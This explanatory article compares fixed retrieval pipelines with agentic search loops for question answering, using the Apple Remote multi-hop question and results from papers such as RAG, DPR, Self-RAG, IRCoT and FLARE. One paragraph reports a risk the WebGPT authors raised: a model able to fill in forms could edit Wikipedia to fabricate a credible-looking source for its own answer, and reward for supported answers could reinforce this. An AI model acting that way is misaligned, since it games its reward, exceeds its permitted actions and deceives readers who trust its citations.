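# Fixed retrieval pipelines and adaptive search loops: who chooses the next step when a language model answers a question

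## Answering from retrieved text: the decisions someone has to make

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that a search component has just fetched, as well as what it learned in training. There are two main designs, with a range of mixed forms between them. In a fixed pipeline, the person who builds the system decides what it will search, and in what order, before any question arrives. In a search loop, which the technical literature often calls agentic RAG, the model writes a query, gets the result, and then decides whether to search again, look more closely at one page, or answer.

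A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token from its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Anything the model can state about the world without help comes from those numbers.

### Why the model needs text from outside

A language model's parameters stop changing when training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists the problems that result. The model's knowledge may be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and it never included some of what people want to ask about, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. Further training on the missing material (fine-tuning) requires access to the parameters, which many commercial providers do not give, and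 it tends to damage abilities the model already had. A model that lacks a fact often produces a plausible invention, known in the field as a hallucination. Even when its answer is correct, the model cannot point to the passage that supports it.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) showed early on that replacing the text a system searches can update its answers. The team built a system that answered from a searchable copy of Wikipedia, and tested it with one copy from December 2016 and another from December 2018. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates and asked questions such as who the President of Peru was. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to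 12% for one pairing and 4% for the other. The team had not retrained the system, so the change in the answers came from the change in the text. Even with the right copy, about three in ten answers were wrong, so retrieval does not guarantee accuracy.

Lewis and colleagues cut every Wikipedia article into 100-word pieces, called passages, for a total of 21 million. A query is the text that goes into a search, and a retriever is the component that returns the passages that best match it. Some retrievers match words. Others compare numerical representations of meaning, so they can connect a query with a passage that makes the same point in different words. A retriever can also be an ordinary web search engine.

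The system then places the passages in the model's input, next to the question. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is called its context window. Windows have grown so much that a whole collection might fit in one, which raises the question of whether search is still needed. In *ALR²*, Li, Verga and colleagues (2024) tested how accuracy changes as the window fills. They hid the two halves of a ten-letter passkey in stretches of Wikipedia text up to 128,000 tokens long. The three models they tested could mostly find a given half at any length. Joining the halves in the right order is trivial in a short text, but the models failed at it far more often as the text grew. Accuracy fell more gently on real questions, with GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers on one test dropping from 59.8% with 4,000 tokens of context to 48.4% with 128,000. Models newer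 than these may well hold up better, but the web is still too large to fit in any context window.

A language model only produces text, so another program, called the harness, has to turn that text into actions such as searches. The designer fixes a format for commands. When the model outputs, say, the word "search" followed by a name in brackets, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's context. This exchange is called a tool call. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) let versions of GPT-3 use commands to search the web, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on a page, quote an extract and end the session. The harness ignored any other output but counted it against the limit on actions. GPT-3 did not know the format of these commands, so the team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model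 to imitate them.

Saying that a model "chooses" or "decides" something here means that the text it generates determines which step the harness runs next. This leaves open whether the model makes choices in any stronger sense.

### A question with two hops

HotpotQA is a test collection whose questions require a reader to combine two or more passages of Wikipedia. One of its questions makes the difference between the designs easy to see: apart from the Apple Remote itself, which device can control the program that Apple first designed the remote to work with? *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses this question in the opening illustration of its method, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and searches. The Prompt Engineering Guide, an online manual, introduces the method with the same example.

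The Apple Remote is a small infrared remote control that Apple released in October 2005. The question does not name the program, so the first step is to find it. The article on the remote identifies the program as Front Row, which plays media on a Macintosh. The article on Front Row lists two ways of controlling it, an Apple Remote or the keyboard function keys, so the answer is the keyboard function keys.

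Each of those two look-ups is a hop, and a question of this kind is called a multi-hop question because it needs several facts, one of which tells you what to look up next. You have no reason to look for an article about Front Row until you have read that it is the program in question.

In this example, a single search with the whole question might find the answer, because the sentence that contains it also contains the words "Apple Remote". Many multi-hop questions have no such overlap. In the second hop, a search for just "Front Row" can easily return the wrong page, because it is also the name of a BBC arts programme, a Philippine documentary series and an album.

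A model can also find the first fact and still get the second wrong. When Li and colleagues gave the question to a model called Command-R, with the relevant text somewhere in a long context, the model correctly wrote that the remote was made for Front Row. It then wrote, as though this too came from the text, that Apple's later Siri Remote works with the program, and it answered "Siri Remote". No search engine was involved, so the error came from how the model used text it already had.

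Scoring adds some noise to results on questions like this one. The usual measure is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it matches the official wording, so "the keyboard" would probably count as a failure here. Yao and colleagues checked a sample of their system's failures by hand and found that 29% were correct answers worded differently from the official ones.

### Four decisions

A person or program answering the Apple Remote question from Wikipedia has to decide whether to search, what to search for, what to do after reading the result, and when to stop. A designer can make all four decisions in advance for every question, or the model can make them as it works.

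| Decision | A designer's rule, written in advance | A model's choice, for the Apple Remote question |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to search | Always search | Search, because the question leaves the program unnamed |
| What to ask | Send the question as the user typed it | Ask about the remote first |
| What to do after reading the result | Hand the top passages over for the answer | Search for Front Row, which the first article names |
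| When to stop | After one search | When a passage lists what else controls Front Row |

One decision is whether to search at all. A search takes time, and the fact may already be in the model's parameters. In one test by Lewis and colleagues, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, so some of the information it needed was in its parameters. It is hard to tell when to rely on them, and Tang and colleagues describe models as poor judges of the limits of their own knowledge. Some systems therefore put the same query to the model in several wordings and search if the answers disagree, rather than asking the model directly whether it knows the answer.

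The simplest query is the question itself, which works well for many questions. For a multi-hop question, it tends to favour pages about the thing the question names, here the remote. Deciding what to ask also includes choosing where to search, because a company's files, an encyclopedia and the open web will return different results for the same query, although Tang and colleagues list the two decisions separately. A bad query is also hard to detect, because the retriever returns its best matches even when they are poor. The answer is then weaker, with nothing to indicate that the query was the cause.

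All the earlier decisions can be made before anyone has seen a search result, but the best next step depends on what the retrieved passages contain. They may contain the answer, name the next thing to look up, or be useless. A designer can write rules for these cases, but has to write them without knowing what the search will return. The simplest pipeline has no such rule and sends the passages on to the answer step whatever they contain. In a search loop, the model can change the remaining steps because of what an earlier step returned. This is called replanning, and it is the main thing a loop is supposed to offer. Only experiments can show whether models in loops really replan or mostly carry on as they would have done anyway.

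A system can stop searching too early or too late. If it stops after the first hop, it has found Front Row but has to guess the rest. If it continues after it has enough evidence, it runs unnecessary searches and fills its context with text that may lower its accuracy. Designers rarely leave this decision entirely to the model. A browsing session in WebGPT ended when the model issued the command to end it, when it reached a maximum number of actions (100 in the main evaluations), or when the quoted extracts reached a maximum total length.

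A system's control flow is the order of its steps, together with the rule that picks the next one. Tang and colleagues argue that retrieval systems should be sorted by who decides the control flow rather than by the number of searches, components or tools. This seems right. A few lines of code can make a system search three times for every question, feeding each result into the next query, but the designer has still fixed what happens in each round and when the rounds end. This designer-written loop looks much like an adaptive search loop, since both search repeatedly and both may answer the Apple Remote question correctly. They differ when a result calls for a step that the code did not provide for.

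Tang and colleagues think model control is useful when nobody can specify the path of the search in advance, but that a fixed workflow may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions. A designer can also assign the four decisions separately, for example by forcing a search for every question, letting the model word the query and capping the number of rounds.

### From one search to many

Programs that combine machine learning with a store of outside knowledge are older than today's language models. IBM's Watson, for example, used this combination to beat the best human players of the quiz show Jeopardy. Lewis and colleagues named retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, with a system that searched once and then wrote. In December 2021 a team at OpenAI published WebGPT, in which the model used a text-only web browser, and in 2022 Yao and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, published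 ReAct. By 2025 search loops had become products. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, dated February 2, 2025, announced a ChatGPT feature that researches a question on the web in many steps, taking tens of minutes. Entrepreneur reported that its papers sometimes ran to more than 10,000 words.

OpenAI called deep research an agent that can do work for its user "independently". In everyday technical use, "agent" means little more than a system in which the model picks the steps. In an older and stronger sense, an agent acts for itself toward an end, and it is far from obvious that a model does this just because it picks the steps. Control over the next step may be what makes a question-answering system an agent. Or the defining property may be something else that tends to accompany such control, such as actually changing course in response to what the system finds.

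When a model chooses its own actions, they can have effects that its answer does not show. WebGPT returned a few paragraphs with references, as a fixed pipeline can, but the model chose up to 100 actions, one at a time, before answering. Nakano and colleagues considered this risk when they built the browser. They allowed the model only to send queries to a search engine and follow existing links, and judged the risk under those limits to be very low. But they pointed out that a model able to fill in forms could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and that rewarding well-supported answers in training would probably have reinforced this behavior once the model had discovered it. Someone who read only the finished answer would have seen a claim with an apparently good source, without knowing that the model had created that source.

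## How a fixed pipeline answers a question

Before anyone asks a question, a fixed pipeline cuts the collection into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers. When a question arrives, the pipeline turns it into numbers too, fetches the passages that match best and places them in the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer. The simplest version does nothing else. Designers have since added components to fix its weaknesses, but each one runs at a set point before or after the search.

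### From a whole collection to a few passages

The first RAG system used the search component that Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) described in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They put the article's title at the front of each 100-word passage, which can supply a name that the passage lacks. The sentence that answers the Apple Remote question, for example, calls Front Row only "the software", so without the title, a passage that began there would not name the program. Every way of cutting articles into passages has risks like this, and the designer has to choose one before knowing what people will ask.

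An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Karpukhin and colleagues used one encoder for passages and another for questions, both with vectors of 768 numbers. The passage encoder runs once over the whole collection, and the system stores the results in an index. For each new question the system computes just one more vector and compares it with the stored ones:

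$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

Here q is the question, p is a passage, and E_Q(q) and E_P(p) are their vectors. The raised T denotes an inner product, which multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other and adds up the results. For example, a question at (2, 1) scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 against a passage at (3, 1) and 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 against a passage at (1, 2). The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores. The designer sets k, usually between 20 and 100 in this work.

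These scores are useful only because of how the team trained the encoders. Each training example paired a question with a passage that answers it. Training raised the score of that pair and lowered the question's scores with wrong passages, including one that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer. Training on a thousand such pairs was enough for the encoders to beat word matching on the team's development questions.

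BM25 is the standard formula for word matching. It scores a passage by the query words the passage contains, giving rarer words more weight and adjusting for repetition and passage length. It has trouble matching a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage that calls Sauron a villain. On a set of real Google queries, the dense retriever had a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. But BM25 did better, 68.8% to 63.2%, on SQuAD, where people wrote each question while looking at the passage and so reused its words. BM25 is also often the safer choice for names, identifiers and code, according to Tang and colleagues. Many pipelines run both methods and merge the rankings.

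### From passages to an answer

The system now has k passages and needs one answer. In the version that Lewis and colleagues called RAG-Sequence, the model works out how probable an answer is with each passage separately, and the system adds up the results:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

The question is x, a possible answer is y, and z is one of the retrieved passages. The weight of that passage is p_η(z | x). The retriever computes the weights by raising e to the power of each passage's score, then scaling the results to add up to one. The letter η stands for the retriever's parameters and θ for those of the model that writes the answer. The product on the right is the probability that this model writes the whole answer given the question and that passage alone. The answer has N tokens, y_i is the token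 at position i, and y_{1:i-1} are the tokens before it. The formula is an approximation because it ignores every passage outside the top k.

For example, suppose the search returns a passage about the Apple Remote with weight 0.7 and one about Front Row with weight 0.3. The model gives "keyboard function keys" a probability of 0.1 with the first passage and 0.6 with the second. The total probability is 0.7×0.1 + 0.3×0.6 = 0.25, and most of it comes from the Front Row passage despite its lower weight. If that passage had not ranked in the top k, it would have added nothing to the total.

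Lewis and colleagues also built a variant, RAG-Token, which repeats the sum for every token, so that different passages can support different parts of one answer. In one example, the system wrote a sentence naming two novels, *A Farewell to Arms* and *The Sun Also Rises*. One passage had most of the weight at the start of the first title, and another had most of it at the start of the second. After the first word of each title the weights evened out, apparently because the model could complete the title from what it had learned in training.

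Most later systems dropped the sum and put all the passages into the prompt together. *DeFT-RAG* (2026), which proposes a method for multi-hop questions, writes this basic design as

$$a = \mathrm{LLM}(Q, R(Q, C))$$

where a is the answer, Q the question, C the collection and R the retriever. For the Apple Remote question this is a real gain. Each term in the RAG-Sequence formula contains only one passage, so the model never has the two articles side by side. With a shared prompt it can take the program's name from one article and the list of controls from the other, provided that the search found both.

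### Repairs before and after the search

A router first decides how much searching a question needs. *Adaptive-RAG* (2024) trains a small language model to sort questions into three classes: answer from memory, search once, or search repeatedly using a multi-step method. The training labels came partly from checking which strategy produced the right answer. In use, the router's only input is the text of the question. If it classifies a two-hop question as one that needs a single search, the system searches once and no later step corrects the mistake.

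Other components change the query. Questions and the passages that answer them tend to look different, since one asks and the other states. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, dealt with this by searching with a made-up answer, a method they called HyDE. A language model gets the instruction to write a passage that answers the question. It may get the facts wrong, but the result resembles a relevant passage. The system generates N such passages, encodes them and averages their vectors together with that of the question:

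$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{N+1}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\hat{d}_k) + f(q)\right]$$

Here f is the encoder, d̂_k is the kth made-up passage, and v̂ is the search vector. Gao and colleagues hoped that the encoder would discard the false details and keep the general subject. They measured ranking quality on a scale that reaches 100 when the most relevant documents fill the top ten places in order. On one web-search test, HyDE raised the score of an encoder that had never trained on examples of relevant documents from 44.5 to 61.3, while BM25 scored 50.6. An encoder that had trained on such examples scored 62.1 without HyDE. Adding HyDE with a small language model lowered that to 60.2, and adding it with a large one raised it to 67.4, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the made-up passages.

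For the Apple Remote question, a model that has retained the name Front Row from training would probably include it in the made-up passage, making the search more likely to find the right article. Naming a different program would make that less likely.

A designer can also have a model split a question into parts. *Hi-Q* (2026) does this for questions that depend on a linking fact. It instructs the model to state exactly two needs, one that establishes the link and one that uses it to reach the answer, and to write a search query for each. For the Apple Remote question, the first query simply asks which program Apple designed the remote to work with. The second has to ask what else controls "that program", because the system has not yet looked up the name. If a pipeline sends both queries at once, the split improves the first search but does little for the second. To fill in the name, the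 system has to wait for the first result before searching again, so it no longer works in a single pass.

Reranking comes after the search. An inner product compares two summaries that the encoders made separately, which is fast but crude. A cross-encoder instead reads the question and a passage together and outputs a relevance score. It can compare individual words across the two, but it has to run once for every pair, and 21 million runs per question would take too much computation. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019) therefore used a fast method such as BM25 to fetch about a thousand candidates and a cross-encoder to rank them. The code example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cuts 100 candidates to ten in the same way.

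The design is still in everyday use. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) applies it to physics papers, and *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) uses it to match claims on social media with the scientific papers behind them. The KhyontekAI team tried passing on 20 to 100 candidates and found only small differences, with 50 slightly ahead. A reranker can move a good passage from fortieth place to first, but it cannot recover one the retriever did not fetch.

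### A rewriter that learns from the final answer

Rules for turning a question into a good query are hard to write, because what works depends on the search engine and on the model that reads the results. In *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023) instead trained a small language model, with 770 million parameters, to write the queries. In their pipeline, this rewriter turns the question into one or more queries, Bing retrieves web pages, and ChatGPT answers from the most relevant text in them. They trained only the rewriter because they could not alter Bing or ChatGPT.

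Training began with imitation. ChatGPT wrote queries for the training questions, the team kept those that had led to a correct answer, and the rewriter learned to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning followed, in which a model tries things out and training makes the outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The rewriter produced a query, the rest of the pipeline ran, and the team scored the outcome. For questions with short answers the reward was

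$$R = \mathrm{EM} + \lambda_f F_1 + \lambda_h \mathrm{Hit} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

EM is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, while F₁ gives partial credit for shared words. Hit is 1 if the retrieved text contains the answer and −1 if it does not. KL measures how far the rewriter has drifted from its starting point. Including this term keeps the rewriter from collapsing into odd outputs that happen to score well. The λs and β weight the terms.

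| Share of exactly correct answers | HotpotQA | AmbigNQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 32.36% | 42.10% | 41.94% |
| Search with the question as written | 30.47% | 45.80% | 43.20% |
| Queries written by ChatGPT | 32.80% | 46.40% | 46.00% |
| Queries written by the trained rewriter | 34.38% | 47.80% | 45.72% |

On HotpotQA, the source of the Apple Remote question, searching with the question as written gave worse results than not searching. Ma and colleagues concluded that multi-hop questions make poor search queries and bring in distracting text. With the trained rewriter, the score was only two points higher than when ChatGPT answered from memory. On PopQA, which asks about less popular subjects, the trained rewriter's queries did slightly worse than those ChatGPT wrote without special training.

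One example is the question "What 2000 movie does the song 'All Star' appear in?" Searching with the original wording found nothing useful, and neither did ChatGPT's rewrite, *movie "All Star" 2000*. The trained rewriter produced *2000 movie "All Star" song*, which found the answer. A model can learn small changes in wording like this from repeated trials with one particular search engine.

Search results change the rewriter's parameters only during training, before the system goes into use. When a user asks a question, the rewriter writes its queries, the search runs, and the results go to ChatGPT, never back to the rewriter. The pipeline that used ChatGPT's query also had no step that could detect the failure and try different words. Ma and colleagues contrasted their method with agents that call a retriever several times and write follow-up questions, and said they aimed to improve the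 single-turn design.

### The Apple Remote question in one pass

A plain pipeline might use Wikipedia as its collection and a small k, say five. Because the question mentions the Apple Remote twice and describes the program without naming it, its vector will probably lie close to passages from the article on the remote, and perhaps to others about Apple's remote controls, such as the Siri Remote or the iTunes Remote app for the iPhone. The top five are likely to include the passage that names Front Row, but may well not include the one that lists the ways to control Front Row. If so, the model will have the first fact but not the second, along with several other remotes that would make plausible wrong answers.

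*DeFT-RAG* uses the term bridge entity for something like Front Row, which connects the facts needed for the answer but does not appear in the question. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), a method for generating test questions, explicitly requires questions of this type to leave out the bridge entity. *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (2019) measured how this omission affects retrieval on HotpotQA, excluding questions that simply compare two things. A single search with the question found the second of the two necessary articles only 27.88% of the time. On MuSiQue, a harder test collection, the basic pipeline in *DeFT-RAG* retrieved every necessary passage for just 7% of three-hop questions.

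A larger k can help retrieve the missing passage if it has some connection to the question. Here, the Front Row article mentions the Apple Remote, so its passage might rank thirtieth, and a pipeline that fetches 100 candidates and reranks them would have a fair chance of moving it to the top. For a passage that shares nothing with the question, k might have to be enormous. Raising k from 20 to 100 increased the dense retriever's success rate on Google queries from 78.4% to 85.4%, but even on these mostly simpler questions, about one in seven still had no answer in the results.

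A long context window lets the designer include all 100 passages, or whole articles instead of fragments. The context is then more likely to contain the second fact, but the model still has to connect it with the first. Command-R went wrong at this step in the test by Li and colleagues.

A model that learned about Front Row in training may also answer correctly from memory, with only the first passage or with no passages at all. Memory can also help before the search, if a rewriter or HyDE adds the name "Front Row" to the query and a single search then finds both articles. Memory works best for subjects that the training text covered well. But when the model uses it in the answering step, the answer again has no passage to support it.

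### What a single pass cannot repair, and what it makes easy

None of these rescues uses what the search returned to decide on another search. The reason is visible in the way *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) sets out the rewriting pipeline:

$$Q^{*} = M_W(q), \qquad D = M_T(Q^{*}), \qquad a = M_R(q \circ D)$$

The rewriter M_W turns the question q into a set of queries Q\*, the retriever M_T turns those into documents D, and the model M_R writes the answer a from the question and the documents joined together (the small circle). The formula for the queries does not include D, so the documents cannot change what the system searches for. A better rewriter makes a bad query less likely, and this paper improves its rewriter by training it further on documents from the relevant field. But a single retrieval cannot recover from a bad query, as Tang and colleagues note, and M_R has no way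 to retrieve more evidence.

The fixed order makes the amount of computation per question easy to predict. A pipeline with a rewriter and a reranker might call the rewriter once, search once, make 100 short runs of the cross-encoder and call the answering model once. The designer knows these numbers in advance, and they are the same for hard and easy questions. Because the steps always run in the same order, even if the model's wording varies, an engineer can replace one component, rerun the same questions and compare the results stage by stage.

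It is also fairly easy to tell which part of a pipeline is at fault. Karpukhin and colleagues could test their retriever without generating any answers, by checking whether the top k passages contained the correct answer. Ma and colleagues used a similar check on AmbigNQ, a set of reworded Google queries. Their trained rewriter raised the share of questions whose retrieved text contained the answer from 76.4% to 82.2%, but the share of correct final answers rose by only two percentage points. Among questions for which the ordinary search had already found text containing the answer, ChatGPT got 58.4% exactly right. Some of the rest were probably correct answers in different words, but a designer would still have good reason to work on the reading step before adding more searches.

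## Designs that share the decisions between designer and model

Many systems fall between a fixed pipeline and a search loop, with the designer making some of the four decisions in advance and a model making the others while the system runs. In the trained rewriter of Ma and colleagues, for example, a model words the query, but the system always searches, passes the results to the answering step and stops after one round. Other designs let a model decide whether to search, how to respond to a result or when to stop, and several give the model parts of more than one decision.

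### A model that decides whether to search

The router in *Adaptive-RAG*, a language model with 770 million parameters, makes this decision once, from the wording of the question. To train it, *Adaptive-RAG* labeled each question with the simplest of the three routes (no search, one search or repeated search) that gave the right answer. If every route failed, it used "one search" for questions from collections of simple questions and "repeated search" for those from multi-hop collections.

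The routes differ greatly in the time they take:

| Route | Time per question | Share of questions the router sent there |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.35 seconds | 8.60% |
| One search | 3.08 seconds | 53.33% |
| Repeated search | 27.18 seconds | 38.07% |

By these figures, the average question takes about 12 seconds, and the repeated-search route accounts for 86% of that time. If every question took that route at the same speed, the average would be 27 seconds. Routing reduced accuracy only slightly. Across six test collections, with an answering model of 3 billion parameters, 42.1% of the routed system's answers contained the correct one, compared with 43.7% when every question used repeated search and 38.9% when every question used a single search.

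The router still made many mistakes. It chose a single search for 31% of the questions that needed repeated search and 47% of those that needed none. A perfect router would have raised accuracy to 49.9%, well above the score for searching repeatedly every time, because extra searching can produce a wrong answer to a question that a simpler route gets right. On SQuAD, for example, repeated search scored 29.6% and a single search 34.0%. A real router probably can't reach 49.9%, because the labels depend on which route happened to succeed, and the wording of a question does not always reveal that. Tang and colleagues point out that the only way to find out whether a router chose wrongly is to run the route it rejected.

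Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, had the answering model make the decision itself, and make it again before every sentence. They added special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one group of which marks whether to retrieve. If the model predicts "no", it writes the next sentence as usual. If it predicts "yes", the retriever fetches several passages, usually five, and the model drafts a separate version of the sentence from each. It also produces tokens that grade the passage's relevance, how well the passage supports the sentence and how useful the sentence is. Code then scores each draft:

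$$f = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + \sum_{G} w^{G} s_t^{G}$$

The first term is the probability of the draft sentence y_t given the user's input x, the passage d and the earlier sentences. G runs over the three kinds of grade, s is the probability the model gives to the best possible grade of that kind, and w is a weight the designer sets. By default, relevance and support have a weight of 1 and usefulness has a weight of 0.5.

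Ordinary models do not produce these tokens, so the team had to train a model to produce them. GPT-4 graded 4,000 to 20,000 examples for each kind of token, and a smaller model learned to imitate its grades. The smaller model then inserted the tokens into 150,000 training examples, and the answering model learned to predict the tokens along with the rest of the text.

The designer keeps some control over the decision to search by setting a threshold. The system searches when the share of probability that the model puts on "yes" exceeds this threshold. Asai and colleagues set it at 0.2 for most tasks, so a model that puts 25% on "yes" triggers a search even though it puts more probability on not searching. For a task that required citations, they set the threshold to zero, so that in effect the designer makes the decision and the system searches before every sentence.

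Self-RAG with 7 billion parameters correctly answered 54.9% of PopQA questions about little-known subjects. The same base model scored 48.7% when it was trained on the same data without the special tokens or passages and then given retrieved passages for every question. This gain is hard to credit to good decisions about when to search, because Self-RAG also chooses among several drafts, and searching less often lowered its accuracy on PopQA. In tests by the *Adaptive-RAG* team, Self-RAG averaged 31.6% across the six collections, while a smaller model that always searched once averaged 38.9%. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different base models.

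### A grade for the search results

Corrective RAG (CRAG) gives a model a narrow part in deciding what to do after a search. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the system retrieves the top k documents and an evaluator grades each one as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. If none is correct, the system searches the web instead. If some are, it removes the irrelevant sentences from them and passes on the rest. The grades determine which of the designer's two branches runs.

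This helps when, for example, a company's own files contain nothing about a question, but it may do little for the Apple Remote question. The article on the remote is clearly relevant, so the evaluator could well grade it as correct, and the system would then answer without the second fact. Grading each document separately does not show whether the documents together are enough. Even if it did, CRAG has no branch that searches for Front Row.

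### Loops in which code fixes each round

To find the second fact, a system needs to search again using what it found the first time. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, did this with a designer-written loop called IRCoT, which is also the repeated-search route in Adaptive-RAG. It relies on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The loop works as follows:

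1. The code searches with the question and collects the top few paragraphs (between two and eight, as the designer chooses).
2. It gives the model the question, all the paragraphs so far and the reasoning so far. The model continues the reasoning, and the code keeps only the first new sentence.
3. If that sentence contains the words "answer is:", or the loop has reached eight steps, the searching ends.
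4. Otherwise the code uses the sentence as its next query, adds the results to the collection, up to a total of 15 paragraphs, and goes back to step 2.
5. When the searching has ended, a model reads the collected paragraphs and answers the question from scratch.

For the Apple Remote question, the first search would probably find the article on the remote. The model might then write that Apple designed the remote to work with the Front Row media program. That sentence is a better query than "Front Row" alone because it identifies Front Row as a media program. But the code searches with it as it would with any other line of reasoning the model wrote, so the model has not chosen to search for anything.

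Trivedi and colleagues compared the loop with a single search, allowing each at most 15 paragraphs. With GPT-3 writing the reasoning, the loop retrieved 11.3 percentage points more of the necessary paragraphs on HotpotQA and 22.6 points more on 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop collection. Answer F₁ scores rose by 7.1 and 13.2 points, respectively. On a third collection, IIRC, the loop retrieved 21.2 points more of the necessary paragraphs, but the answers did not improve, perhaps because GPT-3 already knew the facts. A model with 3 billion parameters using the loop outperformed GPT-3, which is 58 times its size, using a single search.

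IRCoT searches after every sentence of reasoning until it stops, whether or not the model needs help. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed a loop called FLARE that searches only when the model seems unsure of what it is about to write. FLARE uses the probability of each token as a measure of confidence:

1. The code searches with the question, and the model uses the results to begin its answer.
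2. The model drafts the next sentence without any retrieved text.
3. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, a threshold that the designer sets, the sentence stays in the answer.
4. If any token falls below θ, the code turns the draft into a query and searches. The model then writes the sentence again, using the new results in place of the old ones.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the answer is complete.

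The rule for each sentence is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \hat{s}_t & \text{if every token of } \hat{s}_t \text{ has probability} \geq \theta \\ \mathrm{LM}([D_{q_t}, x, y_{<t}]) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ŝ_t is the draft, y_t is the sentence that goes into the answer, q_t is the query and D_{q_t} the documents it returns. As before, x is the user's input and y_{<t} is the answer so far. At θ = 0 the system never searches for a draft, and at θ = 1 it searches for every one.

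A sentence that the model drafts with low confidence can make a bad search query. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching with that sentence might return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore either removes the low-probability words from the query or has a second model turn them into a question, such as which university Biden attended. This works only if low probability indicates a lack of knowledge. If the model assigns high probability to a false statement, FLARE does not search and the statement stays in the answer.

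Jiang and colleagues tested several methods on 2WikiMultihopQA with the same GPT-3.5 model:

| Method | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| No search | 28.2% |
| One search, with the question | 39.4% |
| Search for every sentence, with the previous sentence as the query | 39.0% |
| Model writes search commands, after general instructions | 42.4% |
| Model writes follow-up questions, after worked examples for the task | 47.8% |
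| FLARE | 51.0% |

IRCoT searches with the previous sentence. In Jiang and colleagues' test, this gained nothing over a single search, although Trivedi and colleagues had found a large gain on the same collection. Jiang and colleagues did not reproduce IRCoT exactly, which may explain much of the difference. Their version kept only the latest documents, whereas IRCoT collects paragraphs from every round and writes a new answer at the end. What a loop does with its earlier results can apparently matter as much as how it words the next query.

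The two methods in which the model asked for searches also did worse than FLARE, which applies a simple rule to the model's probabilities to decide when and what to search. Jiang and colleagues found the model's search commands unreliable, and they could not train GPT-3.5 to write better ones. The result may not hold for models trained to write search commands.

More searching did not always help FLARE either. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy stopped rising once it searched for about 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, accuracy fell when it searched for more than 50%.

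In both IRCoT and FLARE, the retrieved text affects what the model writes next, which affects the next query. A system can therefore respond to its results without the model choosing any of its steps, but only in the way the designer specified. If a search fails, IRCoT searches with the next sentence the model writes, and FLARE rewrites its sentence using the poor results. Neither lets the model follow a link, switch to another source or go back and reword a failed query.

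### Plans that the model writes before the first search

A model can also choose every search before it sees any results. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) works this way and has three parts. A language model called the planner writes the complete list of steps. Tools called workers, such as a search engine, a calculator or another language model, carry out the steps. Another call to a language model, the solver, then reads the plan and all the results and writes the answer.

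The planner does not know what the searches will return, so it gives each result a placeholder, which later steps can use. When a worker returns the real text, the harness puts it wherever the placeholder appears. A plan for the Apple Remote question, modelled on the paper's own samples, might look like this:

| Plan | Worker and input | Placeholder for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Find information about the remote | Wikipedia search: Apple Remote | E1 |
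| Identify the program | Language model: which program did Apple first design the remote to work with, given E1? | E2 |
| Find information about the program | Wikipedia search: E2 | E3 |
| Find what else controls it | Language model: apart from the Apple Remote, what can control E2, given E3? | E4 |

If all goes well, E2 becomes "Front Row" and the second search looks up an article that the planner could not have named. The second query can therefore contain the answer to the first, which is impossible when the question is split into two queries that are sent at once.

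Suppose, though, that the search for "Front Row" returns the article on the BBC arts programme. A person would see the mistake and search again, perhaps adding the word "software", but the plan has no such step and no part of the system can add one. The language model in the last row, which is instructed to use the evidence with caution, then has to say what controls Front Row from an article on the wrong subject. It may remember the keyboard function keys from training, or it may give a plausible wrong answer such as the Siri Remote, as Command-R did in the test by Li and colleagues.

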